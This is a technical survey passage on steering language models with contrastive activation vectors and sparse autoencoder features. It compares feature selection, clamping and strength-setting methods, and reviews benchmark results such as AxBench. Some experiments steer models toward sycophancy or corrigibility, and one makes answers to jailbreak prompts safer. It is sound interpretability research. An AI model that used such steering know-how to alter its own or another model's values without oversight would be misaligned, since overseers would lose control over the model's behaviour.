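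It isn't clear how common this is. The researchers screened 50 features in Qwen and found no further cases, but the text had usually already deteriorated at the strengths that changed Qwen's style. Another feature behaved much as its label suggested: the share of answers containing philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at a strength of −1000 to 98.6% at +500. The researchers took their labels from answers to their own prompts, and labels based on a broader collection of text might have been more accurate.

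Choosing a feature for a value should include testing it at a range of strengths in both directions and reading some of the answers. A feature that makes answers more caring at one strength might make them merely sentimental at another. Standard automatic checks can miss the deterioration. In some conditions, detectors for repeated words and very short answers found no broken text even though the variety of vocabulary had fallen to about a third of normal.

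Testing features one at a time isn't enough if the operator plans to use several. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting 500 units of any one left answers to ordinary requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup, intact. When they subtracted all three together, 7 of 72 answers kept the form of a recipe or instructions but had meaningless codes in place of the content. Five other groups of three features, matched for size, produced no such answers in 360 attempts, although they caused other damage. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, subtracting a single feature at a comparable total strength did about as much damage as subtracting three.

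### Letting contrasting texts choose

Operators who have positive and negative texts for a value can use them to choose features instead of relying on labels. They run both sets through the model and the encoder, and compute for each feature j

Δ_j = (average activation on the positive texts) − (average activation on the negative texts)

They then keep a set S of features with large differences and decode these into one vector:

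v_S = Σ_{j∈S} Δ_j d_j

This is a contrastive vector computed in feature space. If S contains every feature, the decoder's constant term cancels, and v_S equals the ordinary contrastive vector minus the average difference in reconstruction error. Any benefit from using the autoencoder must therefore come from leaving features out.

Choosing features can remove the confound in the earlier example, where the positive texts were essays, the negative texts were chat messages, and the difference of (2, 2) contained as much formality as value. If the dictionary has one feature for the value and one for formality, with the same averages, the mean feature difference is also (2, 2). An operator who sees that the second feature is about formality can drop it, leaving (2, 0), and the decoded vector is twice the value feature's decoder direction. The ordinary contrastive vector mixes the two differences,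 and nothing shows the operator which part to remove.

This works only if the dictionary has separate features for the value and for formality. If a single feature responds to formal discussion of the value, the operator can't select the value without the formality. Even if the features are separate, their decoder directions may overlap, so that adding the value feature still makes the text slightly more formal. Someone also has to recognise the formality feature as a confound, which means trusting its label. A statistical rule that keeps the largest differences would keep both features, since both have a difference of 2.

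### Three ways to turn features into a vector

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use a statistical rule of this kind. Their method, SAE-denoised concept vectors (SDCV), scores each feature by

s_j = |Δ_j| / (σ²_pos + σ²_neg)

where σ²_pos and σ²_neg are the variances of the feature's activation within the two sets. The score favours features that differ between the sets but vary little within each. They multiply the activations of the k highest-scoring features by a factor m, leave all other features unchanged, add back the reconstruction error and compute the difference of means as usual. Working this through gives

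v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ_{j∈S} Δ_j d_j

where v is the ordinary contrastive vector. Despite its name, the method doesn't remove the other features. It makes the chosen ones much larger by comparison. In the example, choosing only the value feature with m = 10 changes (2, 2) to (20, 2), which nearly eliminates the confound. Choosing both gives (20, 20), which has the same direction as before. If every positive text is an essay and every negative text is a chat message, formality will vary little within each set, so its feature could even score higher than the value feature. SDCV can reduce random noise, but it can't tell a consistent confound from the value.

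Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts per concept, measuring how much steering increased the share of outputs that showed the target behaviour. For political speech, the increase was 20 percentage points with the ordinary vector and 36 with SDCV. For sycophancy it went from 18 to 24, and for corrigibility from 28 to 30, a difference of one prompt. SDCV had more chances to do well, because the researchers tried up to 35 combinations of k and m, which the ordinary vector doesn't have.

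Chalnev and colleagues instead design a vector for its measured effect on a feature. Their method, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS), starts by steering a model with some vector x and collecting the text it writes. They run this text through the unsteered model and the encoder, and compare its average feature activations with those on text written without steering. The difference y shows which features became more or less common in what the model wrote. They did this for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear function to the results:

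ŷ = xM + b

The matrix M has one column for each feature. Column M_j is the direction in which the predicted effect on feature j increases fastest. The vector b is the part of the effect that doesn't depend on which vector was added, such as a rise in certain very common features. To promote feature j, they compute

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

and scale the result to unit length. The first term promotes the target, and the second counteracts the side effects that steering vectors tend to share. In the example of the month feature, someone who wanted the model to write about months would use the direction that had led to months in the generated text, whatever the month feature's own decoder direction did.

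SAE-TS doesn't need contrasting texts for each new target. The 50,000 steering runs take a lot of compute up front, though, and the operator has to repeat them for every layer. The target also has to be a feature in the dictionary.

Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, combined this with contrasting texts. Feature-guided activation additions (FGAA) begin with the mean feature difference Δ and apply three filters. The researchers set Δ_j to zero for features that are active on more than 1% of tokens, and for features that are most active on the special token at the start of every text. From the rest, they keep the n₁ largest positive and n₂ largest negative differences. The result, t, is a list of features to promote or suppress, with a weight for each. The steering vector is then

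v = Mt/‖Mt‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

which is the same as SAE-TS when t contains only one feature.

Soo and colleagues compared four methods on nine targets, using the M and b that Chalnev and colleagues had fitted. The model continued the words "I think", and another language model rated how well each continuation matched the target and how coherent it was. The score, from 0 to 1, is the product of the two ratings.

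| Average over nine targets | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One feature's decoder direction | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE-TS | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | 0.470 | 0.398 |

Chalnev and colleagues had found nearly the same averages of 0.129, 0.217 and 0.360 for the first three methods on the smaller model. Designing a vector for its effect clearly worked better than using a feature's decoder direction. But most of the targets were topics or moods, such as London, weddings and anger. The two closest to a worldview were Christian evangelism and conspiracy theories. On the larger model, the contrastive vector scored slightly higher than FGAA on both, with 0.380 against 0.364 and 0.420 against 0.413. FGAA's advantage may therefore be smaller for values than its average advantage across all targets.

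### When one concept is spread over many features

A concept that has one feature in a small dictionary may have several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. For example, fairness might be split into features for fair trials, equal pay and sharing among children. Steering with only the feature that has the best label would then affect only part of the value, and a score based on one set of texts might miss the parts those texts rarely mention.

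Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found signs that statistical rankings miss useful features. They kept the 50 highest-ranked features and replaced the next 50 with a random sample from ranks 51 to 150. Over 32 attempts, some of these mixtures steered better than the original top 100. Using more features didn't solve the problem, because performance levelled off or fell beyond a certain number.

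Their solution is to start with the highest-ranked features and add each one's nearest neighbours, meaning the features from a larger pool whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to it. They multiply each neighbour's weight by that similarity, so that less similar features contribute less. (A related shortcut is to choose the features whose decoder directions are closest to a contrastive vector.)

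The researchers added neighbours to four existing selection methods and tested them on three tasks: changing sentiment, reducing toxicity, and choosing between the prompt and the model's memory when the two conflict. On Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, the success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. Most of the gains were small, and half were below about 1.2 points. The largest came from selecting features by mean difference to reduce toxicity in Llama, where success rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. On the larger Gemma3-12B, the success rate rose in 11 of 12 comparisons.

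The chosen features are not always easy to interpret. Of the five features with the highest mean differences for reducing toxicity, one was for strong frustration or anger and one was for vulgar sexual expressions. The other three had labels about creativity in the arts, differing values in relationships, and medical test results. The nearest neighbours of the relationships feature had labels about women's health issues in the workplace and errors in computer code. Either the labels are poor or features with similar directions can detect quite different things. In both cases, an operator would struggle to decide which of the chosen features to remove as confounds.

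Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, replaces differences in average activation with differences in how often features are active. If feature i is active with probability p_A in one set of texts and p_B in the other, then its divergence is

j_i = H((p_A + p_B)/2) − ½H(p_A) − ½H(p_B)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The divergence measures how much the feature's being active or inactive reveals about which set a text came from. For example, a feature that is active 60% of the time in one set and 20% in the other has a divergence of 0.12 bits. With 42% and 2%, the gap is still 40 points, but the divergence is 0.20 bits, because the feature is almost never active in the second set.

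Morise chooses features one at a time, rather than simply taking those with the largest divergence. At each step, it estimates how adding each feature's decoder direction to those already chosen would change the activity of all the features. It then chooses the feature that would bring the overall pattern closest to that of the target texts, skipping any that would move the pattern too far from that of general text. This accounts for overlap between features, but the estimate uses only the SAE's encoder and decoder, not the later layers of the model.

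In the main test, the model had to ask a question about a debate topic and was steered toward a particular kind of question, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. Steering the kind of question is very different from steering a value. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method beat SDCV for six of the seven kinds. For questions about evidence, 85% of the outputs were of the right kind, compared with 49% for SDCV. The exception was questions about scope, where SDCV reached 72.5% and the method 49.5%. On Gemma-2-9B, for five of the seven kinds, the method beat a prompt that asked for the desired kind of question.

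Morise also used a variant of the method to make Llama's answers to jailbreak prompts safer. With ten features, it raised the average harmlessness rating from 4.47 to 4.86 out of 5. Only four of the ten features were visibly related to safety or refusal. The other six activated on phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". They may well help, but someone searching the labels for "safety" would not have found them.

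### The need for labelled texts

SDCV, FGAA and the methods of Liu and colleagues and Morise all need texts already sorted into positive and negative sets. Morise used at least 10,000 generated texts for each kind of question. A contrastive vector needs the same kind of data, but usually much less. These hybrids therefore give up one of the main advantages of a sparse autoencoder, not needing sorted examples. Confounds in the texts can also carry over.

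Choosing sparse autoencoder features gives the operator a list to inspect and edit before steering. Its usefulness depends on whether the feature labels are accurate and whether the operator removes any features. The list is also specific to one dictionary, and training another on the same model may produce different features.

The natural baseline for a hybrid is a contrastive vector made from the same texts, since the operator already has them. Liu and colleagues found that the results of this comparison varied by model and task. For reducing toxicity in Llama-2-7B, the contrastive vector succeeded 67.9% of the time and the best hybrid 85.3%. When the prompt conflicted with Gemma-2-2B's memory, the contrastive vector reached 60.3%, slightly above all the hybrids.

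## Clamping, adding and setting the strength

After building a contrastive vector or choosing a feature, an operator has to decide how to apply it and at what strength. Operators usually add a fixed multiple of a contrastive vector to the residual stream. With a feature, they can add its decoder direction in the same way or clamp its activation. Clamping is equivalent to adding a multiple of the decoder direction that varies from token to token.

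### What clamping does to an activation

Jørgensen and Hansen write out the procedure, which they take from Templeton and colleagues. At every token, including the special one that opens the text, they

1. run the encoder on the activation x to get the list of feature activations z
2. decode z into the reconstruction x̂ and keep the error e = x − x̂
3. replace the chosen feature's activation z_f with the clamp level α, leaving all other features alone
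4. decode the edited list
5. add e back and pass the result to the next layer.

Without the error term, the next layer would receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction. Anything missing from the reconstruction would be lost at every token, even in text unrelated to the feature.

The edited list differs from the original in one entry, and the decoder only multiplies and adds. Decoding it therefore gives x̂ + (α − z_f)d_f, where d_f is the feature's decoder direction. Adding the error back gives

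x′ = x̂ + (α − z_f)d_f + e = x + (α − z_f)d_f

The reconstruction no longer appears in the edit, which uses only the feature's activation and its decoder direction, so it doesn't matter how well the dictionary reconstructs everything else.

Suppose α is 8, and the feature's natural activation is 0 on one token, 3 on another and 10 on a third. Clamping adds 8, 5 and −2 units of d_f, while plain addition adds 8 each time. The table shows how much of d_f these and other common edits add.

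| Edit | z_f = 0 | z_f = 3 | z_f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 8 | +8 | +5 | −2 |
| Add 8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Multiply the activation by 3 | 0 | +6 | +20 |
| Clamp to 0 | 0 | −3 | −10 |
| Subtract 8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Clamping to 8 sets the feature to the same level on all three tokens, which weakens it where it was strongest. Clamping never adds more than plain addition with the same α, because a feature's activation can't be negative. Since most features are inactive on most tokens, the two edits are usually identical. They differ where the text is already about the concept, including text the steered model has just written. Once a model steered toward fairness starts writing about fairness, the feature becomes active on its own, and plain addition still adds the full α to it.

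Multiplying the activation, by contrast, has no effect where the feature is inactive and the largest effect where it is already strong. This might suit an operator who wants a model to give fairness more weight when it already detects a fairness issue, but it won't make the model raise the subject on its own.

The edits differ most when the operator wants to weaken a value. Clamping a feature to zero changes only the tokens where the feature is active, so a recipe or a piece of code will usually come out exactly as before. Subtracting a contrastive vector shifts every token, which makes it much less specific than zeroing. But zeroing removes only what that one feature contributes. If the dictionary spreads the value over several features, the others remain. Zeroing also can't push the model toward the opposite value. An operator who wants a stronger effect can subtract the feature's decoder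 direction, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did, but that edit shifts every token too.

### The level and the projection

Clamping a feature to 8 doesn't fix how far the activation extends along the feature's direction, because other features overlap with it. If d_f has length 1, the projection of the activation onto it is

x · d_f = z_f + Σ_{j≠f} z_j (d_j · d_f) + (b_dec + e) · d_f

Clamping sets the first term and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the feature is clamped at 8, and a second feature, whose unit-length direction has a cosine of 0.3 with d_f, is active at 20. The second feature adds 6 units along d_f, so the projection after the clamp is 14 (ignoring the last term). The projection would be 8 if the second feature were inactive, and 2 if the cosine were −0.3. Later layers take the whole residual stream as input, so the same clamp level can give them quite different amounts of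 the direction. This is likely to matter for values such as loyalty and authority, which the models in Yu and colleagues' study barely separated.

Running the encoder again on the edited activation may not return the clamped level of 8. Before the threshold, the encoder's new score for the feature is the old score plus (α − z_f)(d_f · w_f), where w_f is the feature's column in the encoder matrix. Suppose the feature was silent (z_f = 0) with a score of −2, and d_f · w_f is 0.7. Clamping to 8 then raises the score by 8 × 0.7 = 5.6, to 3.6.

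Clamping can instead set the projection of the activation x onto a unit vector d to α, by adding (α − x · d)d. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) mentions clamping along a fixed direction alongside plain addition as a steering method. Clamping this way doesn't require an autoencoder, so it also works with a contrastive vector. But it overrides whatever other features contribute along d, including the 6 units in the example, and it changes the activation at nearly every token, since the projection is almost never exactly α.

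### Putting strengths on one scale

Strengths in published experiments range from single digits to the hundreds, and the numbers mean little without a scale.

Vector length is the easiest thing to standardise. Doubling the length of a decoder direction and halving its activation levels leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so a level of 8 in one dictionary can add a vector twice as long as a level of 8 in another. Dividing every direction by its length removes this ambiguity. Yu and colleagues do this for both their contrastive vectors and the directions they build from sparse autoencoder features.

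Many experimenters also express a feature's strength as a multiple of its maximum activation on a large collection of text, because some features normally activate more strongly than others. The maximum depends on the texts used, but that may not matter much. When Wu and colleagues replaced the maximums published on Neuronpedia with maximums from their own evaluation texts, most of the differences in steering scores were not statistically significant.

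A bigger problem is that multiples that work well in one model can be far too high in another. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using an Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of 32. The feature's maximum activation was 4.77. Templeton and colleagues had used five to ten times the maximum, which here would be a strength of about 24 to 48, but strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The best strength was only about twice the maximum.

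Louapre couldn't explain why Claude had tolerated so much more. Anthropic (2024) later described its early steering tests as qualitative, so the multiples were not meant as a general recommendation. One possible explanation is that features' maximums may vary in size relative to the rest of the activation, so ten times a small maximum could change the activation only modestly.

Yu and colleagues avoid this by measuring the push against the activation it is added to. They define

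ρ = α / r̄_ℓ

where α is the length of the added vector, with a minus sign if they subtract it, and r̄_ℓ is the average length of the residual stream at layer ℓ. To measure r̄_ℓ, they ran each model on 10,000 random web documents and averaged the length of the last token's activation at each layer. This takes one run per model, before any steering.

The conversion can change how strong a push looks. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used strengths of 500 and 1,000 in Qwen3-1.7B, which give a ρ of 0.32 and 0.63 when divided by the usual activation length at that layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Louapre found that an activation's length was roughly equal to its layer number, and that the best strength at layer 15 was about half the usual length. A push of less than 10 in Llama was therefore larger in relative terms than a push of 500 in Qwen.

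However, ρ is a poor scale for choosing a layer within a single model. Activations get longer in later layers, so the same ρ makes a larger change there. In Louapre's measurements of Llama, a ρ of 0.2 is about 1 unit at layer 5 and 5 units at layer 25. Comparing layers at equal ρ would tend to favour the later one even if it responded no better to each unit. Yu and colleagues therefore chose layers by the effect per unit of α, and used ρ to compare models and readouts.

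They kept ρ between −0.2 and 0.2 to protect the models' general ability, which they measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Within this range, contrastive vectors lowered the MMLU score by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. At ρ = −0.4, one model's score fell by 5.2 points.

Equal ρ doesn't guarantee equal damage, though. At a ρ of 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a contrastive vector lowered MMLU by at most 0.6 points, whether it was added or subtracted, while a direction that combined ten features lowered it by about 3.4 points. The two edits were at slightly different layers (14 and 16), so the directions may not be the only cause. Still, someone who compared the methods at equal ρ and measured only the effect on the targeted value would miss this difference.

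The ratio also doesn't account for how many tokens the operator edits. Yu and colleagues changed only the last token of each prompt and measured the probabilities of the answers. Louapre steered throughout replies of up to 512 tokens, where a bad word early on can degrade everything after it. So a ρ that is harmless on a questionnaire may be too strong for a conversation.

### Sweeping for a usable range

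Since none of these scales predicts the right strength, the operator has to try several strengths and compare the results, which is called a sweep. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 clamp levels for each feature, from 100 to 575, because they didn't expect one level to suit them all. They generated 20 replies at each level, or 400 per feature. They repeatedly chose the level using some of the replies and scored it on the others, to avoid rewarding lucky results.

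In Louapre's sweep, the model answered 50 everyday instructions at each strength. Another language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, following the instruction and being fluent. At low strengths, the replies were like those of the unsteered model. As the strength approached half the usual activation length, mentions of the tower began to appear, and the scores for following instructions and fluency fell abruptly. At higher strengths, the mentions disappeared too, and the model wrote strings such as "E E E E E".

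The usable range of strengths was narrow and depended on the prompt. In Louapre's informal tests, when the prompt was "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made the model say it was a large metal structure, and 11 produced repetitive gibberish. When the prompt asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, and 11 led the model to clearly mention the Eiffel Tower. A strength tuned on one prompt will probably be wrong for others.

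How the operator combines the scores also matters. At the best strength in the sweep, the averages were around 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency. Their mean is 1.08. An unsteered model that scores 0, 2 and 2 has a mean of 1.33, so an operator who chose the strength by the ordinary mean would not steer at all. Louapre instead used the harmonic mean from AxBench, which is zero whenever any of the three scores is zero.

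The harmonic mean of each reply's three scores averaged only about 0.45, although the harmonic mean of the three average scores is 1.0. The gap arises because the scores varied so much between replies. For example, some replies mentioned the tower but had poor fluency, while others were fluent but didn't mention it. Averaging each score separately can make a strength look better than it is, so reading individual replies is useful too. On 400 prompts, the harmonic mean was 0.44 for the steered model and 1.67 for an unsteered model instructed to mention the tower.

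Some signs of oversteering are easy to detect. Louapre measured the share of three-word sequences in a reply that were repeats. In short replies, a share above 0.2 usually meant a real loss of fluency, and across the sweep the share had a correlation of about −0.9 with both fluency and instruction following. Worse instruction following can be an earlier warning. Wu and colleagues found that with every method they tested, stronger steering made replies less relevant to the instruction. The concept score rose and then fell at earlier layers but mostly kept rising at later ones, so a rising score on the value target doesn't mean the strength is still safe.

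Changing how the model picks its words can hide some of the damage from steering. Louapre lowered the temperature, which makes unlikely words rarer, and penalised words the model had already used. Both fluency and instruction following improved. Wu and colleagues decided against such a penalty because people don't normally use models that way. An operator who uses one should keep it on during the strength sweep and shouldn't rely on repetition alone to detect damage.

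Steering several features at once didn't help much either. Louapre found 19 features for the Eiffel Tower and steered eight together, from four middle layers. Testing ten strengths for each would have meant 100 million combinations, so Louapre used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next combination to test. The eight features did only marginally better than one, perhaps because they were redundant or because the noisy scores hid the best combination. Louapre also suggests varying the strength over time, such as by steering only the prompt or only the reply.

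When steering a value, the operator uses the readout in place of the tower score. If the readout is a questionnaire scored from answer probabilities, the model writes no text, so the operator can't see whether it has started repeating itself. In that setting, the nearly equal scores in Andersen and Dichas's study were a sign of trouble. The operator should also have the model write some ordinary replies at the chosen strength. Even Jørgensen and Hansen, who defend feature steering, call it "controlled damage".

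### Two experiments that disagree about clamping

Louapre found that clamping worked better than adding. At the strength that had been best for adding, clamping the Eiffel Tower feature led to more mentions of the tower, as measured by both the judge's rating and a search for "eiffel". Fluency and instruction following didn't get worse.

By the formula above, clamping at that strength can't have pushed harder than adding, so the improvement would have to come from pushing less on tokens where the feature was already active. Louapre offers two explanations but didn't test either. The first, which fits this reasoning, is that adding overshoots once the model has started writing about the tower. The second is that clamping stops the model from activating features that suppress the concept.

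Wu and colleagues found the opposite in an ablation, a side experiment that changes one part of a method. They steered Google's Gemma 2 models toward 500 concepts at each of four combinations of model and layer. They also tried a minimum clamp, which raises a feature to the chosen level but never lowers it. The table shows the average harmonic mean, again on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
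|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 |
| Minimum clamp | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.123 | 0.090 |

On average, adding features scored 0.165 and clamping them scored about 0.09. Both scores are low, and even adding scored well below prompting in the benchmark.

Such a large gap is surprising because the two edits are identical wherever the feature is inactive. Some of the 500 concepts are very general, such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities", so their features may be active on many tokens, where the two edits differ. Several details of the setup could also have put clamping at a disadvantage.

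One is the choice of strengths. Wu and colleagues tried 14 multiples of the maximum activation for each method, from 0.2 to 5 for adding and from 0.4 to 100 for clamping. Only seven of the clamping multiples were below 5, compared with 13 for adding. If the usable range is as narrow as it was in Llama, the coarser clamping grid could easily have missed it for many concepts.

The match between the autoencoder and the model may also matter. For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers steered the instruction-tuned model with autoencoders trained on the base model, because no others were available. For Gemma-2-9B, they had autoencoders trained on the instruction-tuned model. Adding uses only the decoder direction, but clamping also uses the encoder to read the feature's current activation, so a mismatch could hurt clamping more. Clamping's results did come closer to those of adding on the 9B model. Wu and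 colleagues describe this as an improvement with scale, but the better match is an equally plausible reason.

The formula in their appendix also omits the encoder's activation function, which sets weak scores to zero. If their code omits it too, z_f could be negative, and clamping would push harder than intended. With a raw score of −20, even a clamp level of zero would add 20 units. This might partly explain their odd finding that small clamp levels affected the model much as large ones did, but not why the effects were so similar. The code may well differ from the printed formula.

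Louapre's result has a much narrower basis, since it comes from one feature, one concept and one model, at a strength tuned only for adding. Louapre says the two studies aren't directly comparable because the models, concepts and autoencoders all differ. Neither study tested steering a value, so they don't settle whether clamping or adding is better for steering values. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features in Gemma-2-9B and got much higher scores than Wu and colleagues had, which at least suggests that clamping can work in Gemma. But they also chose their features differently and didn't test adding.

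If the test is a questionnaire and the edit affects only the last token of each prompt, an operator can check whether the choice between clamping and adding matters by first running the encoder on those tokens. Where the feature is inactive, the two methods will give identical answers at the same strength. In longer replies, the feature may become active as the model writes, so each method needs its own sweep of strengths, with the same prompts and equally fine steps.

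## Which method steers better on general benchmarks

The best-known comparison of contrastive vectors and sparse autoencoder features is AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in early 2025. The contrastive vectors steered somewhat better than the features, and an ordinary prompt did far better than either. Other researchers have since got much higher scores with both methods, mainly by choosing the feature, or the texts used to compute the vector, more carefully.

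### How AxBench works

In AxBench, a steering method must make a model work a given concept into its answers. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for Gemma Scope features. Typical examples are "References to academic papers and their formatting" and "Biographical information about a person". They drew 500 concepts each for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

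For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 replies to ordinary instructions with the concept worked in. The researchers used the same negative texts for every concept, 72 replies that Gemma itself wrote to other instructions. Their contrastive vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations over all tokens. The feature needs no examples, because the concept came from its label. To give the autoencoder the same information as the other methods, they also tried ignoring the labels and choosing the feature whose activations best separated the two sets.

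They then steered the model at 14 strengths while it answered ten instructions per concept. They used five of the instructions to choose the strength for that concept and the other five to score it. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or zero if any of the three is zero. Since the ratings are whole numbers, the only possible scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at most about one answer in six avoided a zero.

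For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write a steering prompt for each concept, and they fine-tuned the models in several ways, including with LoRA. The table shows the average scores.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
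| ReFT-r1 (a learned direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Feature chosen by label | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with examples | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 |

On average, the contrastive vector beat the feature by 0.074, and the prompt beat the contrastive vector by 0.655, a margin almost nine times as large. The contrastive vector's lead over the feature shrank at later layers. In Gemma-2-9B it fell from 0.131 at layer 20 to 0.018 at layer 31, and in Gemma-2-2B from 0.120 at layer 10 to 0.027 at layer 20.

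In concept-by-concept comparisons with sparse autoencoder features, the contrastive vector had an average win rate of 58.7%, counting ties as half a win, so it won about 17 percentage points more often than it lost. (The paper's text gives 61.6%, but the four settings in its results table average 58.7%.) At layer 31 of the larger model, the win rate was close to even, at 52.2%.

The prompt had an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that this can make the comparison seem unfair. It may be unfair as a test of what the activations contain, but an operator who only wants the effect has no reason to ignore it.

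### A better direction from the same examples

Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation fine-tuning, along with the benchmark. Like a contrastive vector, it is a single direction w that the operator adds to the residual stream at one layer. It comes from the same examples, but the researchers found w by training instead of averaging.

For each token i with activation h_i, they compute a detection score

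a_i = ReLU(h_i · w)

During training, they average the k highest detection scores in a text, multiply w by that average and add the result to every activation. They then adjust w to make the model more likely to write the positive replies. A penalty on all the other detection scores keeps w from responding to most tokens. The same direction must therefore both detect the concept and produce it.

ReFT-r1 scored 0.543, more than twice as much as the contrastive vector, and had a win rate of 81.8% against the feature. Adding one direction at one layer can therefore steer much better than those two methods do, if the direction is better. Training doesn't guarantee a better direction, though. A vector trained only to make the positive replies more likely, without the detection part, scored 0.026.

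The ReFT-r1 result may be slightly optimistic, since the researchers tuned the training settings for it and the other trained methods on ten concepts that overlap with the 500. The 144 examples for each concept cost less than one cent in total, but the operator must name the concept in advance, as with a contrastive vector.

### Were the features or the labels at fault?

Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why the features did badly. A wrong label also lowers only the feature's score, because the judge compares the output with the label even when the feature's decoder direction produces something else. The other methods learn from texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to fit the label, so they steer toward whatever it describes.

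One of the paper's sample answers seems to show this. The feature was labelled "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", and the task was to explain natural selection. With the feature at four times its maximum activation, Gemma's answer read like a conference report, calling natural selection a resounding success and praising the participants' enthusiasm. The judge gave it 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. The text is positive, but "event reports" would have described the feature's effect better.

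Labels can't be the whole explanation, because choosing features with the labelled examples made them much better at detecting the concepts but didn't improve the steering score. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the contrastive vector's 0.942. This fits Arad and colleagues' finding that a feature that reliably detects a concept may not produce it.

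Another objection is that the concepts came from the autoencoder's own list. This partly favours the features, because it guarantees that the dictionary has one for every concept. An operator who wants to steer toward loyalty has no such guarantee. But sampling labels at random also brings in many features that nobody would choose for steering. About a quarter of the concepts were about programming, such as the syntax of C++, and the models had to work them into answers to general instructions.

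The contrastive vectors were also at a disadvantage in AxBench. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts and Gemma wrote the negative ones, in reply to different instructions, so the vectors capture differences in writing style and subject matter as well as the concept. Following the advice to match the two sets would have avoided most of this problem. AxBench therefore probably underrates both sparse autoencoder features and contrastive vectors.

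### Better labels for the features

In 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen responded to AxBench by replacing the automatic feature labels with the tags that users put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They used eleven of its forums, on subjects from cooking to politics.

For each feature and each post, they compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active. If the share is above some threshold, they count the feature as predicting the tag. They then measure how well these predictions match the real tags with a calibrated F1 score:

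F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

Here TP is the number of tagged posts the feature picks out, FP is the number of untagged posts it picks out, and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. The share of posts with the tag is π, and π₀ is a constant set to 0.001. The weight w makes scores comparable between common and rare tags. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so picking out an untagged post counts against the feature about ten times as much as missing a tagged one.

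This suits the data because users often leave out tags for things they mention only in passing. A post about applying for a PhD might mention Europe without being tagged "Europe". A feature for Europe would be active on a few of the post's tokens, and a high threshold keeps such posts from counting. The researchers try 19 thresholds for each pair of feature and tag and keep the best. They then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, and keep the 50 best pairs.

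Steering Gemma-2-9B with these features at layers 17 and 32, with each feature clamped at its own strength, raised scores well above those in AxBench. On several forums, the scores were about level with AxBench's LoRA scores for that model (around 0.6), but they stayed below those for prompting. On the concept rating alone, the features scored nearly as high as prompting, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and relevance.

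An answer can score well and still be odd. With a feature for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly, and this answer scored 1.5 out of 2.

The study shows that well-chosen features can steer much better than AxBench suggested, but not that they steer better than contrastive vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen tested only features and prompts on their new labels, which included plain topics such as dinosaurs, China and Formula 1. They copied the scores for LoRA and contrastive vectors from AxBench, which used Neuronpedia's labels as concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, so LoRA and contrastive vectors might well have improved too.

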